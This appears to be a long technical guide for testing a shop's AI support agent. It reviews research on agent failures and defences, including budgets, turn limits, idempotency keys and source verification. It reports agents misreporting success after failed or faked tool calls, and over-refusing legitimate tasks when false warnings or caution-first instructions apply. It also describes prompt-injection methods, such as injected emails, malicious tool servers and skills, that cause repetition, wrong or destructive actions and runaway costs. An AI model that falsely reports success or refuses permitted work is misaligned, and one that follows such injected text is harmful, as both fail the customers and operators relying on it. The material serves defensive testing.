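In all of these runs, the injected text was part of the user's own instruction. To test outside text, the researchers built two working agents, one that handled a Gmail account and one that analysed spreadsheets in CSV format. Neither failed any of its tasks without an attack. These are the failure rates with an attack:

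| Location of the injected text | Gmail agent: repetition | Gmail agent: wrong action | Spreadsheet agent: repetition | Spreadsheet agent: wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | 90% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| A received email or the spreadsheet | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The second row matters most to the shop because its customers send emails and don't give the agent instructions. Text in received emails caused repetition failures in 20% of cases and wrong actions in 60%. Text in spreadsheets caused neither, even when the file contained only that text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the Gmail agent was more sensitive because its job was to understand messages and act on them, while the spreadsheet agent concentrated on numbers. The support desk's job is much closer to the Gmail agent's.

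### What the 80% headline measures

The abstract of *Breaking Agents* reports failure rates above 80% "in multiple scenarios". In the experiments on single agents, every rate above 80% came from text in the user's own instruction. The highest rate for text from outside sources was 60%, in a test built from only 20 email templates.

The 2024 version also uses "attack success rate" for the whole failure rate under attack, although some of those tasks would have failed anyway. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the repetition text raised the failure rate by 44.1 percentage points, to 59.4%, and the wrong-function text raised it by only 11.1 points. The peer-reviewed version of *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by defining attack success as the increase over the failure rate without an attack. The results and the three models are unchanged.

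A more serious problem is that the agent judged whether it had completed the task. For the 2025 version, people checked all the clean cases and about a tenth of the attacked ones, and found false-positive rates of 1.3% and 2.1%. Errors of that size can't explain an increase of 44 points. However, the paper doesn't report the false-negative rate, and a shop needs both rates.

The measure also doesn't show what went wrong, because a task counted as failed whether the agent repeated a call, ran the wrong function or gave up. An agent that finished the user's task and also carried out the injected action would probably have counted as a success. The wrong-action figures may therefore leave out the fault the shop fears most, a correct ticket with an extra refund.

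The experiments are still useful as early evidence that harmless-looking text can stop an agent from working. They also showed that asking the model to spot such text was a poor defence. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model whether each instruction was harmful or against policy, it flagged every data-theft attack but none of the repetition or wrong-function texts. When they asked about malfunctions instead, it caught 20% of the repetition attacks when it saw the complete prompt, but still none of the wrong-function ones.

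Nobody appears to have repeated the 144 cases on current models, so the 2024 rates shouldn't be used to estimate how a desk built today would behave. *LoopTrap* (2026) tests eight newer models, but it measures how many extra steps they take rather than how many tasks fail. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) studies repeated tool calls that a check of the final answer would miss, because the task mostly still succeeds.

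### Tool faults in current models

Recent benchmarks show which tool faults occur without any attack.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool and 250 that didn't. When a question required a tool, the tool returned a value that differed from what the model had probably learned in training, so the answer showed whether the model had used the result. The best model, Grok 4.3, called the tool and used its result correctly in 86.33% of cases. For 18 of the 19 models, the most common fault was not calling the tool.

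Llama 3.1 70B called a tool on 77.73% of the questions that didn't need one, while Qwen2.5 72B, a model of similar size, never did. At the desk, a model that calls tools unnecessarily could issue needless refunds if the refund tool were available for every email. GLM-4 9B made no tool calls, but some of its answers cited a tool and gave plausible values. A tester who read only those answers would have thought the tool had run.

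Zheng and colleagues disturbed one stage at a time and measured seven models' success rates:

| What the researchers disturbed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| The user's request | 77.3% |
| Execution, such as timeouts and partial results | 68.8% |
| The content that the tool returned | 45.5% |

Models coped worst with bad tool results, and success fell to 14.2% when part of the result was missing. Some of those cases were unfair, since a human reviewer could recover at least part of the answer in only 41 of 60. The ranking still suggests that the shop should test incomplete and contradictory courier replies as well as timeouts. The benchmark only adds noise to single calls, so its success rates are weak evidence about injections or agents that make many calls.

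The surrounding program can also cause a missing call. *ToolBottleneckBench*, by Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), records the first requirement that a run missed and any limit that ended it. Of the failures it graded, 91.5% ended at a limit on tokens, calls or turns, or stopped early because success within the call limit had become impossible. Only 5.5% were wrong conclusions. The limits were strict, with two calls allowed beyond the minimum, so other systems will have a different split. In the six setups that hit the token limit most often, showing the model 128 tools instead of 8 reduced success by 43.7 points. Raising the token limit sixteenfold cut that loss to 2.7 points. Before blaming an injection or the model for a missing refund, the shop should check whether the answer was cut off.

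### A tool that reports success when nothing happened

Even a correct call may fail to change the intended record. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) blocked updates to simulated airline reservations while the tool still returned a success message. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false message, for example by telling the customer that the flight had been changed.

The agents could have discovered the fault by reading the reservation again. In the 101 runs where the agent relied on the message, it had seen the unchanged record beforehand in 17, saw it only afterwards in 27 and never saw it in 57. In 14 of the 17 runs where it had seen the record beforehand, the agent still accepted the false message at the end.

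Models differed greatly in how often they checked the real record. GPT-5.6 Luna had seen it before using the result in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never looked in 30. In a separate comparison of 115 paired runs, the number that relied on the false message rose from 76 to all 115 when the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation back. The desk's program should therefore read the account itself after every refund, rather than let the agent decide whether to check.

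*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests a related fault with 100 tasks in which a required tool visibly fails and the agent may report success anyway. Agents made unsupported reports substantially less often under a policy that tied claims to evidence, and they still gave useful responses. Such a policy could improve the desk's replies.

### Damage that remains after the agent recovers

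An agent that follows an injection may return to its task and still be unable to finish it. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) shows this with a simulated kitchen robot controlled by GPT-4o mini. In one task, the robot had to put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge. The injected text was an instruction to break the mug and an egg.

The researchers ran this task 20 times, using two styles of injection and placing the injected text either in the instruction or in what the robot observed. The robot broke the mug in 19 runs, always before trying to put it away. In five of the runs, the researchers disguised the text as a notice in the robot's surroundings. In each of those five, the robot resumed the task and put away the plate and the bowl, but could not finish.

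An average score would not show this damage. Those five runs completed an average of two-thirds of the task, slightly more than the 60% in ten clean runs, but the share that finished the whole task fell from 40% to zero. With so few runs, the difference in averages means little, but a broken mug makes it impossible to finish the whole task, no matter how many times the test is repeated.

A simulator can conceal harm. In another task, the robot had to slice four foods, including the egg, and the simulator let it slice an egg it had already broken. With the same kind of injected notice, the robot completed 90% of the task on average, compared with 63% without an injection. If a broken egg had been unusable, the robot could have completed at most 75%. The desk's refund stub could conceal harm in the same way if it logged each refund without reducing the amount left to refund, because a second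 refund would then look as valid as the first.

In 10 of the 80 runs in an earlier phase, the robot completed both its own task and the injected goal, so a check for task completion would have passed all 10. Once the model had requested a harmful action, nothing between the model and the simulated kitchen stopped it, except in one case where the simulator rejected the action because the robot didn't meet a physical condition for it.

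Injected text could also cause omissions. In ten runs, text that misdescribed the fridge or redirected the items left the robot unable to put anything away. In nine of those runs, the robot didn't achieve the injected goal either.

The study also suggests that the gap between direct and outside text in *Breaking Agents* may depend on how the text is worded. With a bare command, the robot completed 50% of the harmful actions when the text was in its instruction and 20% when it was in its observations. With three more persuasive styles, the two routes differed by at most 10 percentage points. The researchers ran each combination only five times and inserted the observed text without the errors of a real camera. Still, the shop shouldn't assume that text in an email is much less effective than text in an instruction.

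### Checks for the desk's tool calls

The desk can enforce most of its rules before a call runs, but it needs others when the agent tries to finish and after the payments have settled:

| Check | When code runs it | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | Before each call | The tool is on the shop's list for this kind of ticket |
| Argument limits | Before each call | The order belongs to the sender, the refund is within the limit set by the order database, and the reply goes only to the sender |
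| Order of calls | Before each call | An order lookup has succeeded before any refund, and the refund is confirmed before a reply mentions it |
| Duplicate refunds | Before each refund | No earlier refund for the same item is paid or pending |
| Required calls | When the agent tries to finish | The log contains one ticket, one reply and every lookup or refund that the case needs |
| Final account state | After all pending calls have settled | Refunds, tickets and sent emails match the expected state, and nothing else has changed |

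The list of allowed tools is only as reliable as the ticket's category. If the model chooses the category, an injection that changes "late delivery" to "damaged goods" also gives the model access to the refund tool. The check on the refund amount would still limit the loss, and the shop could require a person to approve larger refunds.

The tester should write down which calls a case requires and which must come before others, rather than a single correct sequence. It may not matter, for example, whether the agent contacts the courier before or after opening the ticket. *ToolBottleneckBench* accepts any sequence that respects the dependencies between calls, and separately checks that the agent made the permitted change and no others. An extra order lookup would pass both checks, but the tester should still count it because it takes time.

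An agent could issue a duplicate refund without any prompt injection, even if it checks whether the first request went through before retrying. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post and the call timed out. The agent checked the list of posts before trying again, and the second attempt succeeded. Then the original request also went through, 90 seconds into the run. The agent reported the task as completed, although two posts were online.

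The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label sent with each request so that the receiving service carries out only one request with that label. In another run in the same study, a key made a blind retry safe. At the desk, ordinary code should create the key from the order number and the item. If the model created it, a confused or manipulated agent could give the second refund a new key, and the payment provider would treat it as a separate request. A key based on the ticket number would not prevent a second refund when a customer emailed twice about the same lamp. If an order contains two lamps, each needs its own item number, or the key will block a legitimate second refund.

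The shop can again test most of these checks without a model by sending saved tool calls to the checking code: a refund before the lookup, a refund to the wrong customer, the same refund twice, and an attempt to finish without a reply. The refund stub should also pay after a timeout in one case and return a false confirmation in another. The shop should pay for the injected runs only after these tests, to learn how often the agent triggers the checks and which faults get past them.

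For each run, the tester should record the first wrong call, the check that stopped it and the final state. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) bases its verdicts on executed actions and state changes, and labels runs separately when a technical failure leaves them unresolved. The shop can do the same, so that a crashed courier stub isn't mistaken for an agent that didn't call it, and still count the customer as unserved.

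The test should wait until the payment provider lists no pending requests, then compare the total refunded with the expected amount. If the tester checks the account as soon as the agent reports success, they will miss a delayed second refund.

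## Testing for endless loops and runaway cost

The tests so far work only if the agent finishes. If it doesn't, there is no final state to check, and the shop pays for every extra call to the model. Even a run that ends with the right ticket and the right refund can cost many times what it should.

### How loops form

A loop forms when the result of one step can send the program back to an earlier one. At the support desk, this could happen in several ways:

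- The program retries an email after unreadable output, and the model repeats its mistake.
- The courier's tool returns an error or an unfinished status, and the agent calls it again.
- A checking step sends a draft reply back for revision, and the revised draft fails the same check.
- The shop's agent and the courier's agent keep answering each other's messages.

All of these paths are useful in normal work. For example, a retry often fixes a temporary fault. But outside text can influence every one of them, and *Breaking Agents* showed that injected text can make an agent repeat itself.

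A loop can also run through systems that the shop doesn't own. If a customer's mailbox answers every message automatically, the desk's reply produces a new email, which opens a new ticket and produces another reply. Each ticket finishes normally, so a limit on turns per ticket would not stop the loop.

### Why the model can't be the one to stop it

*LoopTrap* describes three ways for a program to decide that an agent has finished. The program can ask the model whether the task is complete, treat a response without tool calls as final, or check the result against something outside the model, such as a database record. Most production systems use the first two. Both depend on the model's context, which includes emails and tool results, so text from an outsider can postpone the decision.

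*LoopTrap* measured how much injected text can prolong an agent's run. The attacker controlled only content that the agent read, and the tools were simulated. Across eight models and 60 tasks, fixed texts raised the average number of steps to 2.33 times normal, and texts adapted to the model and task raised it to 3.57 times, with a peak of 25 times. Open-ended tasks were more vulnerable than tasks with a checkable answer. The support desk's program should therefore decide when to stop by checking whether there is one ticket and one reply, rather than by asking whether the agent has dealt with the customer's problem, which is an open-ended question.

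A repeated path also needs an effective bound, which is a limit on steps, time, retries or spending that the program enforces over the whole path, whatever the model outputs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a path without one an infinite agentic loop. The term describes the code, so it applies even though the model will usually stop by itself.

One example comes from bisheng, an open-source platform for LLM applications. Its code calls a model, adds any web search request and the matching tool message to the conversation, and repeats this until the model returns a response with no tool call. Nothing else ends the loop, and each round makes the next prompt longer.

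### Searching code for loops without a limit

Hou and colleagues built an analyser, IAL-Scan, that looks for such paths without running the code. It works like this:

1. The analyser reads a project's Python code and records its loops, its model and tool calls, its exits and limits, and any data that grows from one round to the next.
2. It joins these into a graph, adding the links that eight common agent frameworks create while the program runs.
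3. It searches the graph for cycles that an agent can reach and that repeat a costly call or enlarge stored data.
4. For each cycle, it works out what controls the next round and whether a limit covers the whole cycle.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, discards candidates that look harmless, such as test code.
6. Two researchers read the code behind the remaining alerts.

In July 2026, the researchers reported results for 6,549 repositories. The first four steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the model cut these to 74 alerts. The reviewers confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects. The other six alerts were for paths that had effective limits in places where the analyser had not recognised them.

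The confirmed faults fell into these groups:

| Repeated path | Faults |
|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 |
| Delegation, evaluation or repeated agent runs | 5 |

Some of the retries happen because the program can't read the model's output. A planner in the LiteRAG project catches the parser's error and asks the model for a new plan, with no limit on the number of attempts. In NVIDIA's template for a virtual assistant, the program responds to an empty answer by adding a correction to the conversation and trying again, so the attempts also get longer.

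The frameworks behind these projects offer limits on turns or iterations, but developers sometimes omit them or apply them to the wrong part of the path. For instance, a cap on an inner agent's turns doesn't limit how many times an outer step restarts that agent.

The reviewers confirmed that the 68 findings are structural faults that permit unlimited repetition, but they don't report that an outsider ever caused it in these projects. The count of 47 projects also can't be used to estimate how common the fault is, because the analyser may have missed other affected projects.

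To look for faults that IAL-Scan had missed, the researchers ran two simpler methods, a coding agent and a model that read the files one at a time. Together these flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan had not reported, seven of which were real faults. The true number of misses is probably higher, because the comparison covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate. Even within those projects, the coding agent ran out of time or hit an error in 75, and the other method read only 12,958 of the 34,634 Python files.

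The model-assisted filter also gave different results each time. In three runs, the first four steps produced the same 340 candidates, but the filter kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed faults. With other models, it kept between 41 and 54. If a fault disappears from the second scan, the developers may therefore have repaired it, or the filter may have dropped it. The shop can avoid this problem by reading every candidate itself. The 264 projects averaged 1.3 candidates each, so that shouldn't take long for a single support desk.

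### What a growing conversation costs

An agent's program usually sends the whole conversation to the model on every turn. Suppose that the starting context, meaning the instructions, tool descriptions and email, has *c* tokens, and that each turn adds *g* tokens of tool calls and results. The first prompt then has *c* tokens, the second has *c* + *g*, and prompt number *n* has *c* + (*n* − 1)*g*. Over *n* turns, the model processes

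*nc* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. With *c* = 2,000 and *g* = 1,500, the totals are:

| Turns | Tokens in the last prompt | Input tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15,500 | 87,500 |
| 20 | 30,500 | 325,000 |
| 100 | 150,500 | 7,625,000 |

The hundred-turn ticket has ten times as many turns as the ten-turn ticket but uses 87 times as many tokens. At $3 per million input tokens, the ten-turn ticket costs 26 cents and the hundred-turn ticket costs about $23.

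Many providers cache the part of a prompt that the model has already processed and charge less to reuse it. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and the cache never expires, the 100-turn ticket costs as much as 897,950 full-price tokens, and the 10-turn ticket as much as 22,700. The ratio between the two costs falls from 87 to about 40, but the cost still grows much faster than the number of turns.

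A single large tool result can raise the cost without adding any turns. If the courier returns a 50,000-token record on the second turn of a 20-turn ticket, the program sends that record to the model on each of the remaining 18 turns. This adds 900,000 tokens, which makes the ticket's input 3.8 times as large as usual.

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a small experiment with one document search. The researchers added about 400 tokens of padding to the first tool result only. Each of the next three model calls contained roughly 400 extra input tokens, although the later results were normal. When every result had padding, the excess rose from 404 to 812 and then 1,214 tokens. The agent completed the search in all eight sessions, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the problem.

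### Comparing amplification factors

The amplification factor is the amount of a resource used with an injection divided by the amount used without one. Published studies measure different resources, so a factor is only meaningful if the resource is stated.

*Beyond Max Tokens* reports the largest well-known increase in output. In one of its benchmarks, Mistral Large wrote an average of 87 tokens per request with an ordinary tool server and 57,255 with a malicious one, which is 658 times as many. In 78.2% of the requests, the attack worked and the final answer was still correct. With the ordinary server, 83.8% of the answers were correct.

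The researchers ran these tests in an emulator, on tasks that needed only one tool. They assumed that the attacker controlled the tool server, including its descriptions and everything it returned. That is much more control than an attacker gets from a document or an email, and at the support desk only the courier has it. The factor depends heavily on how short the normal answers are. Across six models and two benchmarks, the average output of attacked requests stayed in a fairly narrow range, from 57,255 to 90,298 tokens, while the factors ran from 66 to 658. A test report should therefore give the token totals for normal and attacked requests as well as their ratio.

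The attack also slowed down other users. When the researchers ran an ordinary workload alongside the attack on the same hardware, its speed fell by about half. If a shop hosts its own model, one bad tool could slow down every ticket.

Studies of deployed agents give smaller factors. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) installed a malicious skill, a package of instructions and code, in a working copy of the assistant OpenClaw. OpenClaw then used 2.7 to 16.4 times as many input tokens as it did for a comparable ordinary request, depending on the model and the setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest factor, going from 13,337 to 218,697 input tokens, but it wrote only 1,273 output tokens. A test that counted only output tokens, the main measure in *Beyond Max Tokens*, would have missed most of the cost. About nine-tenths of Gemini's input came from the cache, so the real bill was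 probably lower than the 29 cents the researchers calculated from list prices.

An expensive run can also fail. At the most aggressive setting, the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 19 cents to about a dollar, and the model never returned the expected result.

Zhang and colleagues report a much larger number, 14,293, but they divided the input tokens of a whole session by those of its first call, which isn't the usual way to calculate an amplification factor. By that measure, an ordinary ten-turn ticket at the support desk has a ratio of about 44, because it processes 87,500 input tokens in total and its first prompt has 2,000.

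The researchers studied denial-of-wallet attacks, which run up the bill of someone who pays for a service by use. At list prices, the most expensive of 69 attacked sessions cost $3.40, while the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost 2.5 cents. The ordinary sessions had a different task, though, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. When the researchers compared attacked and ordinary sessions that all lasted four turns, the cost ratio was between 0.88 and 1.31. This suggests that much of the extreme cost came from additional turns.

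The program's own limit can also determine the factor. In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) raised the number of tool calls in one business task from 5 to 200, a factor of 40. The agent stopped at 200 only because that was its limit. With a limit of 400, the factor might have been 80. If a run ends at a limit, the tester should therefore mark its factor as a minimum.

| Study | Highest figure | What it counts | What the attacker controlled |
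|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | 658 | Output tokens, in an emulator | A tool server |
| Yu and colleagues | 94 | Requests to a program interface, in a simulated service | The user's request and an added tool |
| *LoopTrap* | 25 | Steps, with simulated tools | Content that the agent read |
| *Clawdrain* | 16.4 | Input tokens, in a working installation | An installed skill |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14,293 | Session input divided by first-call input | Mainly tool results |

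The *LoopTrap* row is the closest match for the risk from customers' emails, although its tools were simulated and its tasks were not support tickets. The shop needs its own measurements from its paired clean and injected runs. The token counts from these runs should separate input from output, and cached input from uncached.

### When every call passes and the total doesn't

Many programs limit the tokens in each model call, but this doesn't cap the total cost of a task. Suppose the shop allows at most 200,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per call. In the 100-turn ticket above, the longest prompt has 150,500 tokens, and each answer might be a 300-token tool call. All 100 calls stay within both limits, but the ticket uses more than 7.6 million tokens.

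*Beyond Max Tokens* capped each answer at 16,384 tokens, but the attacked requests still averaged more than three times that amount, spread over several calls. A cap on each call limits the total only if the number of calls is also capped.

When the researchers capped tokens and tool calls for the whole session, the worst possible cost fell, but the attack still often succeeded and used as much of the allowance as it could. The shop should set each ticket's cap at an amount it can afford to lose, rather than assume that normal tickets will keep the average low.

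### Testing the limits

The tester can again use stubs to check most limits, without an injection or a real model:

| Limit | How the tester triggers it | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | A model stub always asks for another order lookup | One very large tool result |
| Time | The courier stub answers slowly | Many fast, expensive calls |
| Retries | A model stub always returns unreadable output | A loop in which every call succeeds |
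| Context | The courier stub returns a very long record | Many short turns |
| Spending | A model stub reports high token use for each call | Tool actions that use no tokens |

For each limit, one run should finish just below it and another should try to exceed it. The first shows that the limit leaves room for allowed work. In the second, the tester checks that the agent makes no further model calls, that a person receives one ticket listing what the agent has already done, and that the desk moves on to the next email. The ticket needs this list because the agent may have paid the refund before the limit stopped it.

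Retries can multiply because different layers of software may each have their own. If the network library, the parsing code and the job queue all make three attempts, one unreadable answer can lead to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 model calls. Each layer's log would show only three attempts, so the tester should count the calls that reach the model stub.

A time limit can also fail because some programs stop waiting for a call without cancelling it, so the provider keeps working and charging. The test should leave the stubs running after the time limit and check for late results, such as a delayed refund.

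When a conversation reaches its context limit, the program has to shorten it or stop. Zhang and colleagues compared deleting old tool results with replacing them with short factual summaries generated by ordinary code. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents whose old results were deleted completed 2 with each of two providers. Agents given summaries completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. The shop's test should include emails that depend on an early lookup. Otherwise, the shop may approve a limit that saves tokens by removing the order from the agent's context.

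A program should check its spending limit before each call. If it adds up the cost only afterwards, the last call can exceed the limit by up to the price of that call. The program can instead set aside the most the call could cost, then return the unused part when the call ends. To test this, the tester can set a budget that covers two and a half calls and confirm that the third never starts.

### Sub-agents and repeated sessions

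A turn limit on each agent doesn't limit the total number of turns across all agents. Suppose the main agent can take 20 turns and start one sub-agent on each, and every sub-agent can also take 20 turns. The sub-agents can then take 400 turns in total while each one stays within its limit. With another layer of sub-agents, the number rises to 8,000.

All sub-agents working on a ticket should draw on one budget. Because they can run at the same time, the program has to check the balance and reserve money for a call in a single step. Otherwise, if 10 cents remain and three sub-agents check the balance at the same moment, each may make an 8-cent call, and together they spend 24 cents. To test this, start three sub-agents at once with only enough money for one call and count the calls that reach the model. Restarting or renaming a sub-agent should not give it a new allowance.

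Resource use can also build up across sessions. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, found 36 resource-exhaustion flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. Users exploited these flaws by typing requests directly, and the attacks filled memory or disk space instead of running up a token bill. One agent limited the turns in a session and the time for each download but kept the downloaded files after the session ended. An attacker could stay within both limits and eventually fill the disk by repeatedly opening new sessions.

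The support desk has the same weakness if it limits only individual tickets. A thousand emails that each use up a one-dollar limit cost a thousand dollars. A daily limit for the whole desk would cap the loss, but one attacker could use up the day's budget and leave every other customer waiting. The shop can reduce this risk with a smaller limit per sender, although an attacker can use many addresses. The tester should exhaust one sender's budget and check that the desk still answers other senders.

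### Limits that interrupt legitimate work

A limit has to be low enough to stop an attack without interrupting work on a difficult ticket. Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of limits together, on prompt size, context growth, repeated tool use and spending. When they replayed 41 recorded attacks, the limits stopped all of them under each of three settings.

The middle setting, which allowed five tool-using turns in a row, interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. The researchers then changed the turn limit to depend on how fast the context grew. The new rule interrupted none of the 60, and the full set of limits still stopped all 41 attacks, but the spending limit continued to stop 7 of the workflows.

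In a separate test, a fixed budget of 10 cents interrupted 9 of 24 legitimate tasks, each after the agent had passed nine of ten milestones. Another policy released up to 16 cents as the program verified progress. The agent completed 22 tasks under that policy, compared with 13 under the fixed budget. The second policy also allowed more spending, so the test can't show whether checking progress helped.

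The shop can base its limits on the clean emails in its test set. If the longest legitimate ticket takes 14 turns, a limit of 20 leaves some room. By the formula above, that limit allows at most 325,000 input tokens when tool results are their usual size. The tester should report how many clean emails each limit interrupts and the amplification factor for the injected ones.

Such limits may be uncommon in published code. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 public projects that connect agents to tools and found a working safeguard in 17, only one of which limited cost. But most of these projects were tool servers, and the maintainers of one widely used toolkit replied that the application that runs the agent should limit what returns to the model. So the desk's developers should not expect a tool supplier to do this.

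### The Bounded Autonomy defence

In November 2026, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, published a defence that combines a shared budget with a limited chance to recover. A program outside the model controls it:

1. Before the run, the program divides the task into fixed subtasks. The agent can plan within a subtask but can't add new ones.
2. Each subtask receives one token budget, based on earlier runs without attacks. Retrying or restarting the subtask doesn't renew it.
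3. Every model call goes through a gateway, which reserves the highest possible token use beforehand and records the actual use afterwards.
4. A subtask counts as complete only when the program has confirmed the result in the business data, such as an order record.
5. If a subtask runs out of tokens or stops making progress, the agent may try to finish it with tokens from a recovery pool. The pool holds 10% of the total budget, allows three attempts per run, and never refills.

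The tokens already used, those reserved for current calls, and those left in the accounts always add up to the original total. The run can't use more than that total if all calls go through the gateway and the provider's token counts are correct.

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 127 tasks from a customer-service benchmark, using Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They compared it with the same agent with the same subtasks but without the budgets, the gateway or the recovery pool. When there was no attack, the defence made little difference overall. Qwen completed 76% of the tasks either way, DeepSeek completed 86% with the defence and 83% without it, and token use changed by less than 2%.

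These are the results for Qwen at the highest level of each attack:

| Attack | Tokens per task without the defence | Tokens per task with it | Saving | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text added to the conversation up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 14 points fewer |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points fewer |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 5 points more |

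The defence worked best against the large tool result, where the attack raised token use to about 5.1 times the normal level without the defence and only about 1.2 times with it. Against repeated long text, the defence saved tokens but reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed from 57% to 43%. Those tasks were legitimate, so the defence made the disruption worse for the people who requested them. The gain of 5 points under false timeouts could easily be chance with 127 tasks.

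The recovery pool raised the share of tasks the defended agent completed from 21–31% to 55–64%, averaged over all levels of each attack. A team that copied the strict budgets but left out the recovery step could therefore turn a costly attack into one that blocks most of the affected tickets.

The timeout test is weak evidence about endless loops. Chen and colleagues injected at most four errors per task, after which the tool worked again, and the undefended agent also had a step limit. The saving may have been only 5.1% because there was little excess to remove. A harder test would use a courier stub that never recovers.

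This defence would suit the support desk fairly well, because the desk has few subtasks and the shop can confirm most of them against the order database. The shop would still have to calculate new budgets whenever it changed the model, because the researchers fitted theirs separately for each model and each type of work. It would also have to keep its check for duplicate refunds, because a second refund call uses so few tokens that it would fit within almost any budget.

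## Testing for legitimate work that is refused or blocked

An induced refusal happens when software declines or blocks a legitimate task because outside text made the task look dangerous or forbidden. For example, a support desk can stay within its budget, have a working refund tool and lose nothing to theft, yet still refuse to refund a customer with a broken lamp.

### Three reasons for stopping

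The desk might decline to pay a refund in any of these situations:

| Kind of stop | What the desk reads | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct stop | The order database shows an earlier refund for the same lamp | Pay nothing and explain why |
| False alarm | A customer asks the shop to disregard an earlier email, and a filter mistakes this for an attack | Handle the email normally |
| Induced refusal | The courier's reply contains a false notice that the order is frozen | Check the shop's own records and pay the refund |

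*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a stop as correct only if the agent leaves the critical action undone and either refuses openly or asks for clarification. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and stop on the other, which contains a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a contradiction between two records. A pair counts only if the agent gets both tasks right, so an agent that always refuses scores zero.

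The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. In 17.8% of the runs where it should have stopped, the agent took no critical action but didn't say it was declining, which at the support desk would leave the customer with neither a refund nor an explanation.

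Since most of these models are too ready to act, a developer might reasonably tell an agent to be more careful.

### False warnings and cautious agents

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, November 2026) showed how that advice can backfire. Xiao took tasks from AgentAbstain and added a false compliance warning to text that the agent would read, such as the body of a document. The warning came from an unverified outside source and the official records had not changed, so the agent should have completed the task. The warning could reach the agent in 51 of the 63 suitable pairs. In the other 12, the tools dropped the added text first.

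Three models did the tasks with and without the warning. They worked first under the original instructions and then under "caution-first" instructions, which told them to stop at any sign of risk. Xiao counted the pairs in which the agent passed the clean task but failed the same task with the false warning:

| Model | Induced failures, original instructions | Induced failures, caution-first | Clean tasks passed, original | Clean tasks passed, caution-first |
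|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% | 96% |

The caution-first instructions did the most damage to Gemini, the model that had resisted the false warnings best. Its failures rose from 5 pairs to 44, but its score on clean tasks didn't change, so a developer who tested only clean tasks would have missed the damage.

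The new instructions probably overrode the judgement that had protected the model, because they required it to stop for any warning, whatever its source. In one run, DeepSeek noticed that the official record listed a document as approved and unrestricted, but still relied on the warning in the text.

Three models are too few to show that more robust models are generally affected most. In a separate analysis of 16 publishing tasks, DeepSeek's rate rose from 25% to 75%. Gemini is the more robust of the two, but its rate rose less, from 12% to 50%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 44%. Most tasks had only one run per condition, and another model judged the answers, so some failures may have been ordinary mistakes.

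The tone of a warning may matter as well as its source. Xiao described the same legal hold either as a warning or as plain facts about a lawsuit. In seven tasks, DeepSeek always stopped for the warning and never for the facts. The other two models showed smaller differences that could be due to chance, and the effect didn't appear consistently in the publishing tasks. If the effect is real, an agent could obey a false warning and overlook a real restriction that is stated plainly.

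### Checking where a warning came from

Xiao's remedy is to have the agent verify a warning before it abstains:

1. Each record carries a label that shows how far the agent should trust its source.
2. If a warning comes only from a low-trust source, the agent looks for confirmation in the official records, a verification tool or the content itself.
3. If the agent finds confirmation, it stops and alerts a person.
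4. Otherwise, it completes the task and may mention the warning.

On 15 document-analysis tasks with false warnings, the models completed these shares:

| Model | Original instructions | Caution-first | Verify before abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |

The remedy also did better than caution-first instructions on the publishing tasks, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini completed slightly fewer of those tasks with it than with the original instructions.

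An attacker who can change the official records can defeat this remedy. The models abstained on 0 to 27% of the document tasks when the warning's label was accurate, and on 0 to 20% when Xiao forged only the label. The forged label had more effect on Gemini in the publishing tasks, raising its abstentions from 25% to 38%. When Xiao also changed the official records in the document tasks, the models abstained on 93 to 100%. Abstaining was the right response to those records, even though they were false.

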